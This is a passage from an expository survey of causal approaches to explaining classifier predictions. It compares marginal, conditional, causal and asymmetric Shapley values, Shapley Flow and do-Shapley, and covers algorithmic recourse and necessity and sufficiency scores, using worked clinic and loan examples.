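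- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between this prediction and the average one.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit.

The axioms determine how to divide v but not how to compute v(S) from a classifier, which needs a value for every input. There are three main ways to choose values for the missing inputs.

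- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The missing features come from the whole dataset, whatever the known ones are.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The missing features come from cases that match the known ones.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The missing features take the values they would have if someone had set the known ones. This is an interventional expectation, and computing it takes a causal graph.

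Many papers use "interventional" for the marginal version instead, because it describes an intervention on the program's inputs.

### Two worked cases

A small example shows the effect of this choice. Let X1 be a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X2 be X1 plus independent noise from the same distribution, so the graph is X1 → X2. Take a case in which both equal 1. After observing that X1 = 1, we should expect X2 to be 1. After observing that X2 = 1, we should expect X1 to be only 0.5, because half the variance of X2 is noise. Setting X2 to 1 leaves the expected value of X1 at 0, because X2 has no effect on X1.

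One simple model returns X2 and another returns X1. For both, the average prediction is 0 and the prediction for this case is 1, so the features' credits sum to 1. With two features, the credit for X1 is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1,2}) − v({2}).

| Model | Version | v({1}) | v({2}) | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = X2 | marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f = X2 | conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
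| f = X2 | causal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f = X1 | marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f = X1 | conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| f = X1 | causal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The marginal credits depend only on which input the model uses. The conditional credits also depend on the statistical dependence between the features, so X2 gets a quarter of the credit from a model that doesn't use it. The causal credits pass from effects to their causes but not the other way. X1 therefore gets half the credit when the model uses only X2, while X2 gets none when the model uses only X1.

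### True to the model or true to the data

The argument over v(S) began with SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined v(S) as a conditional expectation. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation, which is the same if the features are independent. Other researchers then looked for better approximations of the conditional expectation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) objected in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this work was misdirected because the marginal expectation was the right quantity to use.

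Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real feature from the input that records it. In the clinic, these are the patient's fingers and the tick that the clerk enters for them. The two normally agree, but somebody could change the tick without changing the fingers or any other entry on the form. If the question is how the program responds to its inputs, the missing entries should therefore come from their ordinary distribution, which gives the marginal version. This argument assumes only that inputs cause outputs, so Janzing and colleagues can stay neutral about what causes what outside the computer.

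An example of the problem has two yes-or-no features that always agree and a model that returns the value of the first. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional values give half of this difference to the second feature, which the model never uses, while marginal values give that feature nothing.

They also ran experiments, but these add little. They used linear models throughout, on simulated data with 3 and 10 features and on 10,299 records from smartphone motion sensors. They defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the marginal values came closer to this than the conditional ones. But for a linear model, that product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional values could not have come closer. The experiments only show how far apart the two versions are.

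*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and gives an example for each. In the first, people who have been turned down for a bank loan want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then reset up to ten features to the average, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features high that the model barely used. This is the right test for someone who wants a different answer from the bank's software, but it can't show whether the applicant would be any more likely to repay.

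Their second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that drops most of its features, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, so it may drop the true cause. Conditional values still give the dropped genes some credit.

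Conditional values are "true to the data" but can mislead about causes, because they also credit a gene that has no effect but is correlated with one that does. They still helped here because a researcher choosing genes for further tests would rather have a few false leads than miss a cause. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal values did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating what the conditional values required took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

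In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the explanation, and conditional values gave it credit because it is correlated with the other features. They suggest using conditional values to detect whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature such as race. Rawal and colleagues claim that RoT can also do this.

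The two sides can both be right because they answer different questions. Marginal values describe what the program would do if someone changed an entry, while conditional values describe how much one learns about the program's output by learning a feature. Karimi's objection to LIME also applies to marginal values, since freely changed entries can describe people who could not exist, such as a husband who has never married. With conditional values, readers can easily mistake information for influence. Neither kind of value shows what would happen to the prediction if the feature itself changed, along with everything that depends on it.

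### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) address that third question in *Causal Shapley Values*. They do not distinguish the real feature from the model's input, so do(X = x) represents a change to the patient rather than to the value entered on the form.

1. Choose an order for the features and start from the average prediction.
2. Set the first feature to its actual value, let the features that depend on it respond, and record how much the expected prediction changes.
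3. Do the same for each later feature, keeping the earlier ones fixed.
4. Repeat for all the other orders and average.

Each change is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change from setting the feature to its own value while the other features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the other features respond. In the first worked case, where the model uses only X2, the half unit for X1 is entirely indirect and that for X2 is entirely direct. Marginal values contain only direct effects because the other features never respond.

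The assumed graph can change a feature's causal credit even when the data stay the same. Heskes and colleagues consider four explanations for a correlation between X1 and X2: X1 causes X2, X2 causes X1, a hidden variable causes both, or each influences the other. If the model reads only X2, the conditional credits are the same under all four, but the causal credit for X1 is positive if X1 influences X2 and zero otherwise.

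Few users could draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues instead ask the user to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. The user doesn't have to order the features inside a group, but does have to specify whether any remaining correlation between them comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Setting one feature changes the others in the group under mutual influence, but not under a hidden common cause.

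In the clinic, fingers and cough would form a single group with a hidden common cause, since nobody recorded smoking. Suppose that the software uses the lower threshold and flags everyone who coughs. It flags 37.5% of patients, which leaves 0.625 of credit to divide between the two signs when a patient has both. If the user correctly chooses a hidden common cause for the group, the cough gets all the credit. If the user chooses mutual influence by mistake, stained fingers get 0.03, because 44% of people with stained fingers cough. If the clinic later records smoking but the software doesn't use it to classify patients, then for a smoker who coughs, smoking will get 0.05 and the cough 0.57, because smoking raises the chance of a cough to 48%.

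The two older versions, marginal and conditional values, are special cases of causal values. When all the features are in one group, causal values equal marginal values if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional values if they influence one another. Janzing and colleagues can still use an older version without assuming a causal graph of the world, because their interventions act on the program's inputs.

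To test the method on real data, Heskes and colleagues predicted daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012 with XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. They assumed a causal order of long-term trend, then season, then weather. Two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, had similar temperatures (13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius) and similar predictions (6,117 and 6,241 rentals). Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also gave credit to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

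The second kind of explanation seems more natural. Heskes and colleagues support it with psychological research on how people explain events by contrasting them with what is normal, but they leave it to future user studies to test whether it serves people better. Both explanations describe the bicycle model correctly, so checking them against the model can't show which one serves people better.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

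Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already brought in causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional v(S) and change the averaging. The user gives each order π a weight w(π), with the weights summing to 1, instead of weighting all orders equally. Usually the user gives zero weight to any order that places an effect before its known cause. Frye and colleagues think it is reasonable to give up symmetry in this way because, if one feature completely determines another, one may want to credit the cause alone, and symmetry would force an even split.

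In the first worked case, the only remaining order is X1, then X2. Adding X1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1, and adding X2 then changes nothing, so the credits are (1, 0). The credits are also (1, 0) in the second case, where the model uses X1 and ignores X2. The asymmetric credits alone therefore don't show which of the two features the model uses.

Frye and colleagues' main example with real data is a neural network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 76% for always predicting the larger class. They placed age, sex, race and native country before eight other features, such as education, occupation and marital status, in the causal ordering. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, which accounted for about 3% of the accuracy. The network relied mostly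 on features later in the ordering, but sex predicted enough of those to be informative by itself. The analysis needed only this crude ordering, which is hard to dispute because a person's job, for example, does not affect their age.

The opposite rule, effects first, is useful for questions about discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions. In both, women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, men also benefited more often from referrals by other men, which the data did not record. Overall admission rates were similar in the two sets, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the fair set and 64% and 36% in the unfair one. With department placed before gender, gender received zero credit in the fair set and positive credit in the unfair one, so the method detected an effect of gender that department choice did not explain. But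 the user has to decide beforehand that department choice is a legitimate influence. If the university had steered women towards the competitive department, the same calculation would have hidden that discrimination.

Sometimes the order in which features are added produces the pattern of credit. Frye and colleagues trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps, and added the steps in time order when computing the asymmetric credits. These credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary ones stayed within a factor of ten throughout. Each recording was an arbitrary second from a longer period, so its beginning was no more informative than its end. The early steps got the credit because they were added first and the later ones repeated the same information.

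Heskes and colleagues found that asymmetric values can also change when neither the model nor the data does. In their example, a model returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the prediction is 1, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2 leaves the data unchanged, but the asymmetric credits become 0 and 1/2, while the causal ones stay at 1/4 each. They also point out that asymmetric values built on conditional expectations give the same result for a hidden common cause as for mutual influence. They still see a use for combining asymmetric orders with the causal v(S) when there is a clear sequence in time and people want the root cause.

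### Shapley Flow

The worked cases suggest why one number per feature may not be enough. When the model reads only X2, there are good reasons to credit either X2, which the model uses, or X1, which produced it. Causal values split the credit, and asymmetric values give it all to X1. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids the choice by crediting the arrows of the graph instead of the features. It adds the model's output to the graph and compares the case being explained with a background case, such as a typical patient.

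1. Set every variable to its background value.
2. Choose an order for the arrows that leave each variable.
3. Follow the arrows from the root causes, passing along each variable's actual value and updating the variables that receive it.
4. Whenever a path reaches the model's output, credit the change in the output to every arrow on that path.
5. Average over the possible orders.

With a background of 0 for both variables, the arrows X1 → X2 and X2 → output each get one unit of attribution for the model that uses X2. For the model that uses X1, the arrow X1 → output gets one unit and the other arrows get none. The two models now have different attributions, and the reader can see both the direct source of the prediction and the root cause.

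The scheme has an extra axiom, boundary consistency. It applies to any line across the graph that separates the root causes from the model's output. The credits on the arrows that cross the line must add up to the difference between the two predictions, and if two lines cross the same arrow, it must have the same credit for both. So as much credit flows into a variable as flows out of it. A line just before the output gives marginal values, and a line just after the root causes gives asymmetric ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two sides in the dispute over v(S) were drawing the boundary of "the model" in different places.

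They tested the method on linear models, for which they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. One dataset was artificial, with 10 variables linked at random. The other came from a US nutrition survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements. The table gives the average absolute error over 1,000 cases.

| Method | Direct effects, nutrition | Direct effects, artificial | Indirect effects, nutrition | Indirect effects, artificial |
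|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The perfect score is limited evidence for the method, because Wang and colleagues gave it the same graph that defined the true effects. They present the experiment as a sanity check. They drew the nutrition graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. The table also omits causal Shapley values, the closest competitor. It does show that asymmetric values are a poor guide to both direct and indirect effects, even with the right graph.

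One person from the nutrition survey shows how people misread conditional values. A non-linear model predicted the risk of death, and the conditional credit for this person's age was −0.26, as if being older were protective. The marginal credit was 0.10 and the asymmetric credit was 0.16. Wang and colleagues traced the negative sign to magnesium in the blood. This person's level was typical of someone older, so learning the true age after the magnesium level lowered the estimated risk. The negative value correctly describes what one learns from the person's age, but it is badly wrong as an account of what ageing does to the prediction.

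### Credit for a prediction and credit for an outcome

All the versions so far divide a prediction among the features, so a symptom can get most of the credit even when the causal graph of the features is correct. In the clinic example, the cough has no effect on the disease, but it received 0.57 of the causal credit even after smoking was added to the form. Flaxman and colleagues found the same pattern with TreeSHAP.

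Do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, divide the real-world outcome instead. They use the same formula with v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], the expected outcome after someone sets the features in S to the values x_S. For a smoker with stained fingers and a cough, setting all three features raises the probability of disease from 25% to 40%. Smoking gets all 15 percentage points of credit, and the stained fingers and cough get none.

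This is the right answer for a doctor who wants to know what made the disease more likely. But the calculation doesn't use the classifier f, so replacing f with another classifier for the same disease would leave the credits unchanged. Do-Shapley values satisfy the four axioms for their own v(S), but they don't add up to the prediction. Calculating them also requires more knowledge than calculating the others, because the graph must include the outcome and any hidden causes it shares with the features. With such a graph and suitable data, one can calculate the effects without an experiment, but for some graphs no amount of observational data is enough.

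| Method | Causal knowledge needed | What it produces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | one number per feature | realistic inputs |
| Conditional | none | one number per feature | zero credit for features the model ignores |
| Causal | a partial order, and a reason for the correlations within each group | one number per feature, divisible into direct and indirect effects | zero credit for features the model ignores |
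| Asymmetric | a partial order | one number per feature | symmetry |
| Shapley Flow | a complete graph with a function for each variable | one number per arrow | a single score for each feature |
| Do-Shapley | a graph that includes the outcome and hidden common causes | one number per feature | credits that add up to the prediction |

### Wrong graphs and current use

The worked cases also show how an incorrect graph can change the credits. The same data could have come from a process in which X2 causes X1, where X2 is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2 and X1 is half of X2 plus noise with variance 1/2. The means, variances and correlation are identical, so no amount of data on X1 and X2 alone could show which way the arrow points. For the model that uses X2, reversing the arrow changes the causal credits from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) and the asymmetric credits from (1, 0) to (0,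 1). The marginal and conditional credits do not change.

The user could not detect the mistake from the results. The credits add up to the right total under either graph because efficiency holds for any order and any v(S). Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and they want an expert to check it first. But experts disagree too, so a user who is unsure can compute the credits under each ordering that the experts consider plausible and see which conclusions hold under all of them. In the example, X2 gets at least half of the causal credit under either ordering, but which feature gets more of the asymmetric credit depends on the ordering.

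Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can often be computed when only part of the causal graph is known. If the user knows nothing about the graph, asymmetric values reduce to ordinary conditional Shapley values, but causal values still require the user to choose whether dependence between features comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. Wang and colleagues left open whether Shapley Flow could work with a partly known graph.

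Estimation can add further error even when the graph is right. The number of possible sets S doubles with every added feature, so programs usually sample them. Conditional and causal values also require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. Heskes and colleagues assumed that their features were jointly normal, and Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to generate the missing values. If the assumption or the network is poor, the credits will be wrong. Marginal values avoid this problem and take much less computation.

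Causal and asymmetric values are now available in standard software. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes both from a partial ordering of the features. The user must supply the ordering and specify whether each group of features is subject to confounding. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of v(S) a source of controversy, and compares the marginal and conditional versions on four prediction tasks with US census data. It lists Frye among the supporters of the interventional version, although he and his co-authors work with conditional expectations.

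Marginal values are the safest choice for someone who wants to check or contest a program's decision, because they need no graph and give no credit to inputs the program ignores. Causal values and Shapley Flow are more useful when people can change the features themselves and the order of causes is not in serious doubt, as with season and temperature.

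## Counterfactuals and advice computed from an assumed causal model

An attribution divides up the prediction that a person received, but someone whom a bank has turned down usually wants to know what would have led to a different one. The standard answer is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest case x that gets the other class:

minimise dist(x, x_person) subject to f(x) ≠ f(x_person).

The user chooses how to measure distance and can exclude impossible cases, such as a lower age. The search treats each feature as a number that can change while the others stay the same. That is reasonable for describing the program but causes problems when people use the explanation as recourse, because a person who changes one fact about her life often changes others.

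### The loan example

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera illustrate this with a loan in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). A bank's program approves an application if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which gives her a score of $200,000. If only one feature changes, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their savings:

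savings := 0.3 × salary + U.

Here U stands for everything else that affects savings. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the score. Her score is $25,000 too low, so a $10,000 raise is enough. The full calculation follows the same three steps as the smoker's counterfactual in the first section.

1. Abduction: find her U. Since 25,000 = 0.3 × 75,000 + U, it is $2,500.
2. Action: set her salary to $85,000, leaving her U and the equation for savings alone.
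3. Prediction: recompute her savings, which come to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her score is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, exactly what she needs.

The result is a structural counterfactual. Here it is a single case rather than a probability, because U is an added term in the equation and so the facts determine U's value.

The ordinary advice would also have got her the loan. With a salary of $100,000 she would have saved $32,500 and scored $262,500, far more than necessary. In other cases, ordinary advice can fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who want a higher rice yield and learn that a field at a higher altitude would have one. If every 100 metres of altitude cools the field by one degree, moving uphill may not raise the yield. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in an explanation will generally produce the case it describes only if those features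 don't affect any others. Otherwise the person also has to keep the other features fixed, for instance by heating the field, and the distance measure doesn't count that effort.

They therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest case:

minimise cost(A) subject to f(x_A) ≠ f(x_person),

where A is a set of interventions and x_A is the structural counterfactual that results from them. This formulation can handle features that a person can't set directly but can influence, such as a credit score. It also distinguishes between replacing a cause and adding to it. Setting savings to $30,000 with the do-operator cuts the link to salary, as if the applicant had given up her saving habits. If she borrows $5,000 from her family, she adds to her savings and keeps the habit.

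The causal model can't determine which action is easiest for her. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature, so the $10,000 raise counts as about half as much effort as $5,000 of extra savings. Many applicants would probably find saving the $5,000 easier.

Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary search recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which according to the causal model would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Across 50 rejected applicants, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. They had already proved that the lowest-effort action cannot require more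 effort than an ordinary recommendation that works, so only the size of the difference is informative. That size depends on a four-variable graph that they assumed and on linear equations that they fitted to the records.

Other methods still search for the nearest case but use causal knowledge to make it more realistic. *Causal CSSE* (Krauss, Balbino and Nobre, 2025) takes the causal links between attributes into account and searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate cases and keeps the best. Karimi and colleagues had objected to an earlier method of this general kind, by Divyat Mahajan and colleagues, which penalises cases that break the causal equations. Acting on a feature that has causes in the model breaks its equation, so the penalty pushes the search towards features without causes, such as birthplace and age. Even a realistic case also doesn't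 show which action would lead to it.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

The loan model includes the bank's prediction but not whether the applicant would repay. The clinic example shows why this omission matters. A woman with stained fingers and a cough can still get a negative prediction by washing off the stain, and causal recourse would advise her to do so, since clean fingers don't affect the cough. The software then classifies her with people who have clean fingers and a cough, 46% of whom are ill, but her own probability of disease is still 0.70.

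König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a better prediction, from improvement, a better outcome. They add the outcome Y to the causal model and look for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely enough:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y is good after a | the person's features) ≥ γ.

The user sets γ, for example at 0.95. Only changing a cause of the outcome can improve it, so the recommendations never include changing a symptom or a proxy.

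In the clinic's model, the only cause of the disease is smoking. Of the 219 people with both signs, 192 smoke, and 144 of these smokers are ill. According to the equations in the first section, a quarter of the 144, or 36, would have been ill even if they had never smoked. Adding the 9 non-smokers who are ill gives 45 of the 219, so the woman's risk would have been 21% instead of 70% if she had never smoked. This is a good explanation but useless as advice, because she can't undo years of smoking and the model doesn't include the effect of stopping now. A causal model meant to produce advice has to represent the actions still open to the person.

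Someone who improves also wants the classifier to accept them. König and colleagues show that an optimal classifier remains accurate when people act only on causes of the outcome, provided that the model leaves out no common causes. They also show that the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the classifier's threshold. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%. The clinic doesn't meet the condition on common causes because it never recorded smoking. If nobody had ever smoked, only a third of the people with both signs would be ill, but the software would still flag all of them.

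König and colleagues compared the three kinds of advice in four simulations, with 10 runs of 200 people each. The table shows how many people actually improved and how many were accepted by a classifier refitted to the same original data. The results for causal and improvement-focused recourse are from the versions that use the full structural causal model with a target of 0.95.

| Simulation | Improved: ordinary | Improved: causal | Improved: improvement-focused | Accepted after refit: ordinary | Accepted after refit: causal | Accepted after refit: improvement-focused |
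|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes of Y | 41% | 49% | 95% | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| Three features, one an effect of Y | 17% | 23% | 96% | 67% | 73% | 98% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% | 76% | 66% | 98% |
| Covid infection | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 99% | 95% |

In the programming simulation, an employer predicts an applicant's skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advice from ordinary and causal recourse was to polish the GitHub profile, for instance by adding more commits (recorded changes to code), while the advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or more experience. Following the improvement-focused advice took about 100 times as much effort as following the causal advice, on a scale that König and colleagues chose. They conclude that refitted classifiers are unlikely to accept people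 who followed the other two kinds of advice, but in their own Covid simulation the acceptance rates were 99% and 100%. The evidence on improvement is more consistent, although every simulation assumed correct causal knowledge.

The refits in the table used data from before anyone had acted on the advice. König and colleagues also considered refits on data that include people who followed it. In their small Covid example, a hospital admits visitors without symptoms, and the advice from both older methods is for rejected visitors to suppress their symptoms with cough drops, because that is easier than getting vaccinated. The classifier's accuracy for people who follow this advice falls from about 95% to about 5%. After a refit on data from before and after people acted on the advice, the classifier rejects everyone who isn't vaccinated, with or without symptoms, so taking cough drops no longer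 helps anyone get in.

Researchers call predictions performative when they change the data on which later predictions depend. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines ordinary, causal and improvement-focused recourse in a single causal model of the features and the outcome. The model's noise terms can represent hidden influences, such as the enthusiasm for coding behind someone's GitHub activity. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) includes this feedback in the optimisation, so the classifier must remain suitable after people follow its advice. It gives conditions under which stable and nearly optimal solutions exist and can be computed efficiently, and reports tests on semi-synthetic and real data. Both papers still assume a known causal model, and the second leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

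König and colleagues argue that advice should aim at improvement because a bank that guarantees acceptance without improvement commits itself to misclassifying people. Without the guarantee, applicants may put in the effort for nothing. This argument is convincing when the refusal was correct and the person has time to act. But 66 of the 219 people flagged by the clinic are healthy. They need a corrected prediction rather than better health, and washing their hands would give them one. König and colleagues accept that people who want to contest a decision need other explanations. If a person's country of origin raised their predicted Covid risk, an ordinary counterfactual that changes only the country is more useful.

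### Equations that no data can verify

As with the smoker in the first section, structural counterfactuals depend on equations that nobody can check, and this is the main objection to them. Suppose the true equation for savings in the loan example is

savings := 0.3 × salary + U below a salary of $80,000, and 0.3 × salary − U above it.

If U is normally distributed around zero, as in the simulation by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, then U and −U have the same distribution. The old and new equations therefore produce the same spread of savings at every salary, even in an experiment that assigns salaries at random. But under the new equation, the applicant, whose U is $2,500, would have only $23,000 in savings after her raise. Her score would be 85,000 + 5 × 23,000 = $200,000, the same as before, and the bank would turn her down again.

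*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves the general point with two three-variable models of this type. The models agree on every observation and every experiment, but for one person they give counterfactual values of 0 and K, where K can be any positive whole number. If an action affects other features, in general no amount of data can guarantee that it will work unless the true equations are known. Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's features can be compatible with several values of the noise.

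A bank could follow people through their raises and see what happens to their savings. That would be useful evidence against an equation as odd as the one above. But using it to infer what would have happened to the same person requires another assumption, that U stays the same in the meantime.

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice when only the causal graph is known. One assumes that the noise is normally distributed and simply added, then averages over many possible equations, giving more weight to those that fit the data. The other makes no assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, meaning those who share all the features that the action can't affect. Either way, the method looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

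E[f after the action] ≥ 0.5 + λ × (standard deviation of f after the action),

where f is the classifier's estimated probability of approval. A larger λ makes the advice safer but more costly.

Tests of these methods used simulated loan applications with seven variables, including income, savings and education. An action "worked" if it led to approval under the true equations, and its cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range.

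| Equations used for the advice | Worked, linear classifier | Cost, linear classifier | Worked, neural network | Worked, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4% | 80% | 94% |
| One set of fitted flexible equations | 41% | 15.6% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0% | 100% | 100% |
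| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7% | 95% | 100% |

The results for a single set of equations show a risk in the earlier method. The smallest change that should work usually takes a person exactly to the threshold, as the $10,000 raise did, so even a small error in the equations can leave them short. Adding a safety margin fixes most of this, but makes the required change 14% larger when averaging over equations and 50% larger when averaging over similar people. In a smaller test where the noise was not simply added, averaging over similar people worked every time and averaging over equations worked 95% of the time. But all the methods had the correct graph and there were no hidden common causes, so these tests don't show what happens when the graph is wrong.

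Averaging over similar people also changes what the advice means. In the clinic, smoking affects both fingers and cough, so we can't use either sign to pick out people similar to the woman. The answer is then the risk for everyone if nobody smoked, which is 10%. Data can support that figure, but it ignores her cough. The individual answer, which takes her cough into account, was 21% with the original equations and would be 13% with the alternative of unrelated weaknesses. No data could show which of these two is right.

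Karimi and colleagues think the right choice depends on what the noise represents. If U is a lasting trait of the applicant, such as thrift, it makes sense to keep it fixed and compute an individual counterfactual. If U includes circumstances that may change by the next application, such as an unusually expensive year, the average effect is more appropriate. This distinction works well for advice about the future, when the person's circumstances will change anyway, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the bank refused her last month. *Algorithmic Recourse* also points out that ordinary explanations, when used as advice, rely on their own untested assumption that features don't affect one another or that people can hold them fixed without effort. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lists the 2020 definition of recourse as the earlier formulation and also needs assumptions about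 the underlying causal model.

### Necessity and sufficiency scores

It is sometimes possible to avoid choosing between equations by reporting a range. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built a system called LEWIS that explains decisions with two probabilities:

- The necessity score applies to people with a positive decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been negative if a given attribute had had a different value.
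- The sufficiency score applies to people with a negative decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been positive if the attribute had had a different value.

In Galhotra and colleagues' loan example, the program refused an applicant, Maeve. The sufficiency score for the purpose of her loan is 28%, which means she would have had a 28% chance of approval if she had wanted the money for furniture. The program approved another applicant, Irrfan. The necessity score for his credit history is 53%, which means there is a 53% chance that the program would have refused him if his credit history had been worse. Galhotra and colleagues also compute the scores for whole populations and for groups such as men and women. For recourse, they look for the smallest intervention with a high sufficiency score.

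Both scores are counterfactual, so the causal graph and the data can limit their possible values but don't generally determine them. In the clinic, the software flags 384 of every 1,000 smokers and 54 of every 1,000 non-smokers. If none of the smokers had ever smoked, it would have flagged only 54 of every 1,000. So at least 330 of the 384 flagged smokers would not have been flagged if they had never smoked, which puts the necessity score between 86% and 100%. If smoking never prevents anyone from being flagged, the score is 86%. The sufficiency score is the share of unflagged non-smokers whom the software would have flagged if they had smoked. By the same reasoning, it lies between 35% and 41%.

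These ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and they hold for any equations that fit the graph and the data. They are narrow partly because nothing in the model causes smoking, so comparing the rates for smokers and non-smokers directly gives its effect. They also describe all flagged smokers as a group. Ranges for one woman with a particular history would usually be wider, because there is less data on people like her and the equations that fit can give more varied answers.

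### Explanations in words, and wrong graphs

Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, use the causal model to explain an outcome in ordinary language. Their example is a man of about 93 called Hans, whose mobility is 26.2, compared with an average of 35.6. In their graph, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility. Asked why Hans's mobility is bad, the method works backwards along the arrows and compares each of his values with the average:

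1. His health is also below average. Since better health increases mobility, his mobility is bad "because of" his health.
2. His age is above average and age harms health, so his health is bad because of his age.
3. His food habits are good and good food improves health, so the explanation adds "although".
4. Age has a larger effect on health than food does, so his health is bad "mostly" because of his age.

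These Structural Causal Explanations give Hans more information than a list of attribution scores would, because they show which causes act directly and in which direction. However, they explain his mobility rather than a classifier's prediction of it, and they don't calculate what his mobility would have been if he had been younger. In the clinic, the same rules would attribute every ill smoker's disease to smoking, although a quarter of these smokers would have been ill anyway. Zečević and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work.

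The method accepts the output of any algorithm that learns a causal graph from data, which makes errors in the graph easy to notice. One such algorithm assumed linear relationships, but the true ones in Hans's data were nonlinear. It added an arrow from age to mobility and reversed the sign of the effect of food on health. The resulting explanation said that Hans's mobility was bad despite his high age, mostly because of his bad health, which was due mostly to his good food habits. This is obviously absurd, but if the variables were unfamiliar, readers could easily mistake the same kind of error for a discovery.

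Zečević and colleagues also asked 22 people to judge what causes what in four everyday examples. Their answers fell into a few clusters and varied more as the number of variables grew. Some thought treatment and recovery affect each other, which a graph without cycles can't represent. Explanations based on their answers were closer to the expected ones than explanations based on the learned graphs. This is weak evidence that people could draw a reliable graph for a new classifier, because the study had only 22 participants and the examples were familiar.

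## What observational data can establish about causes

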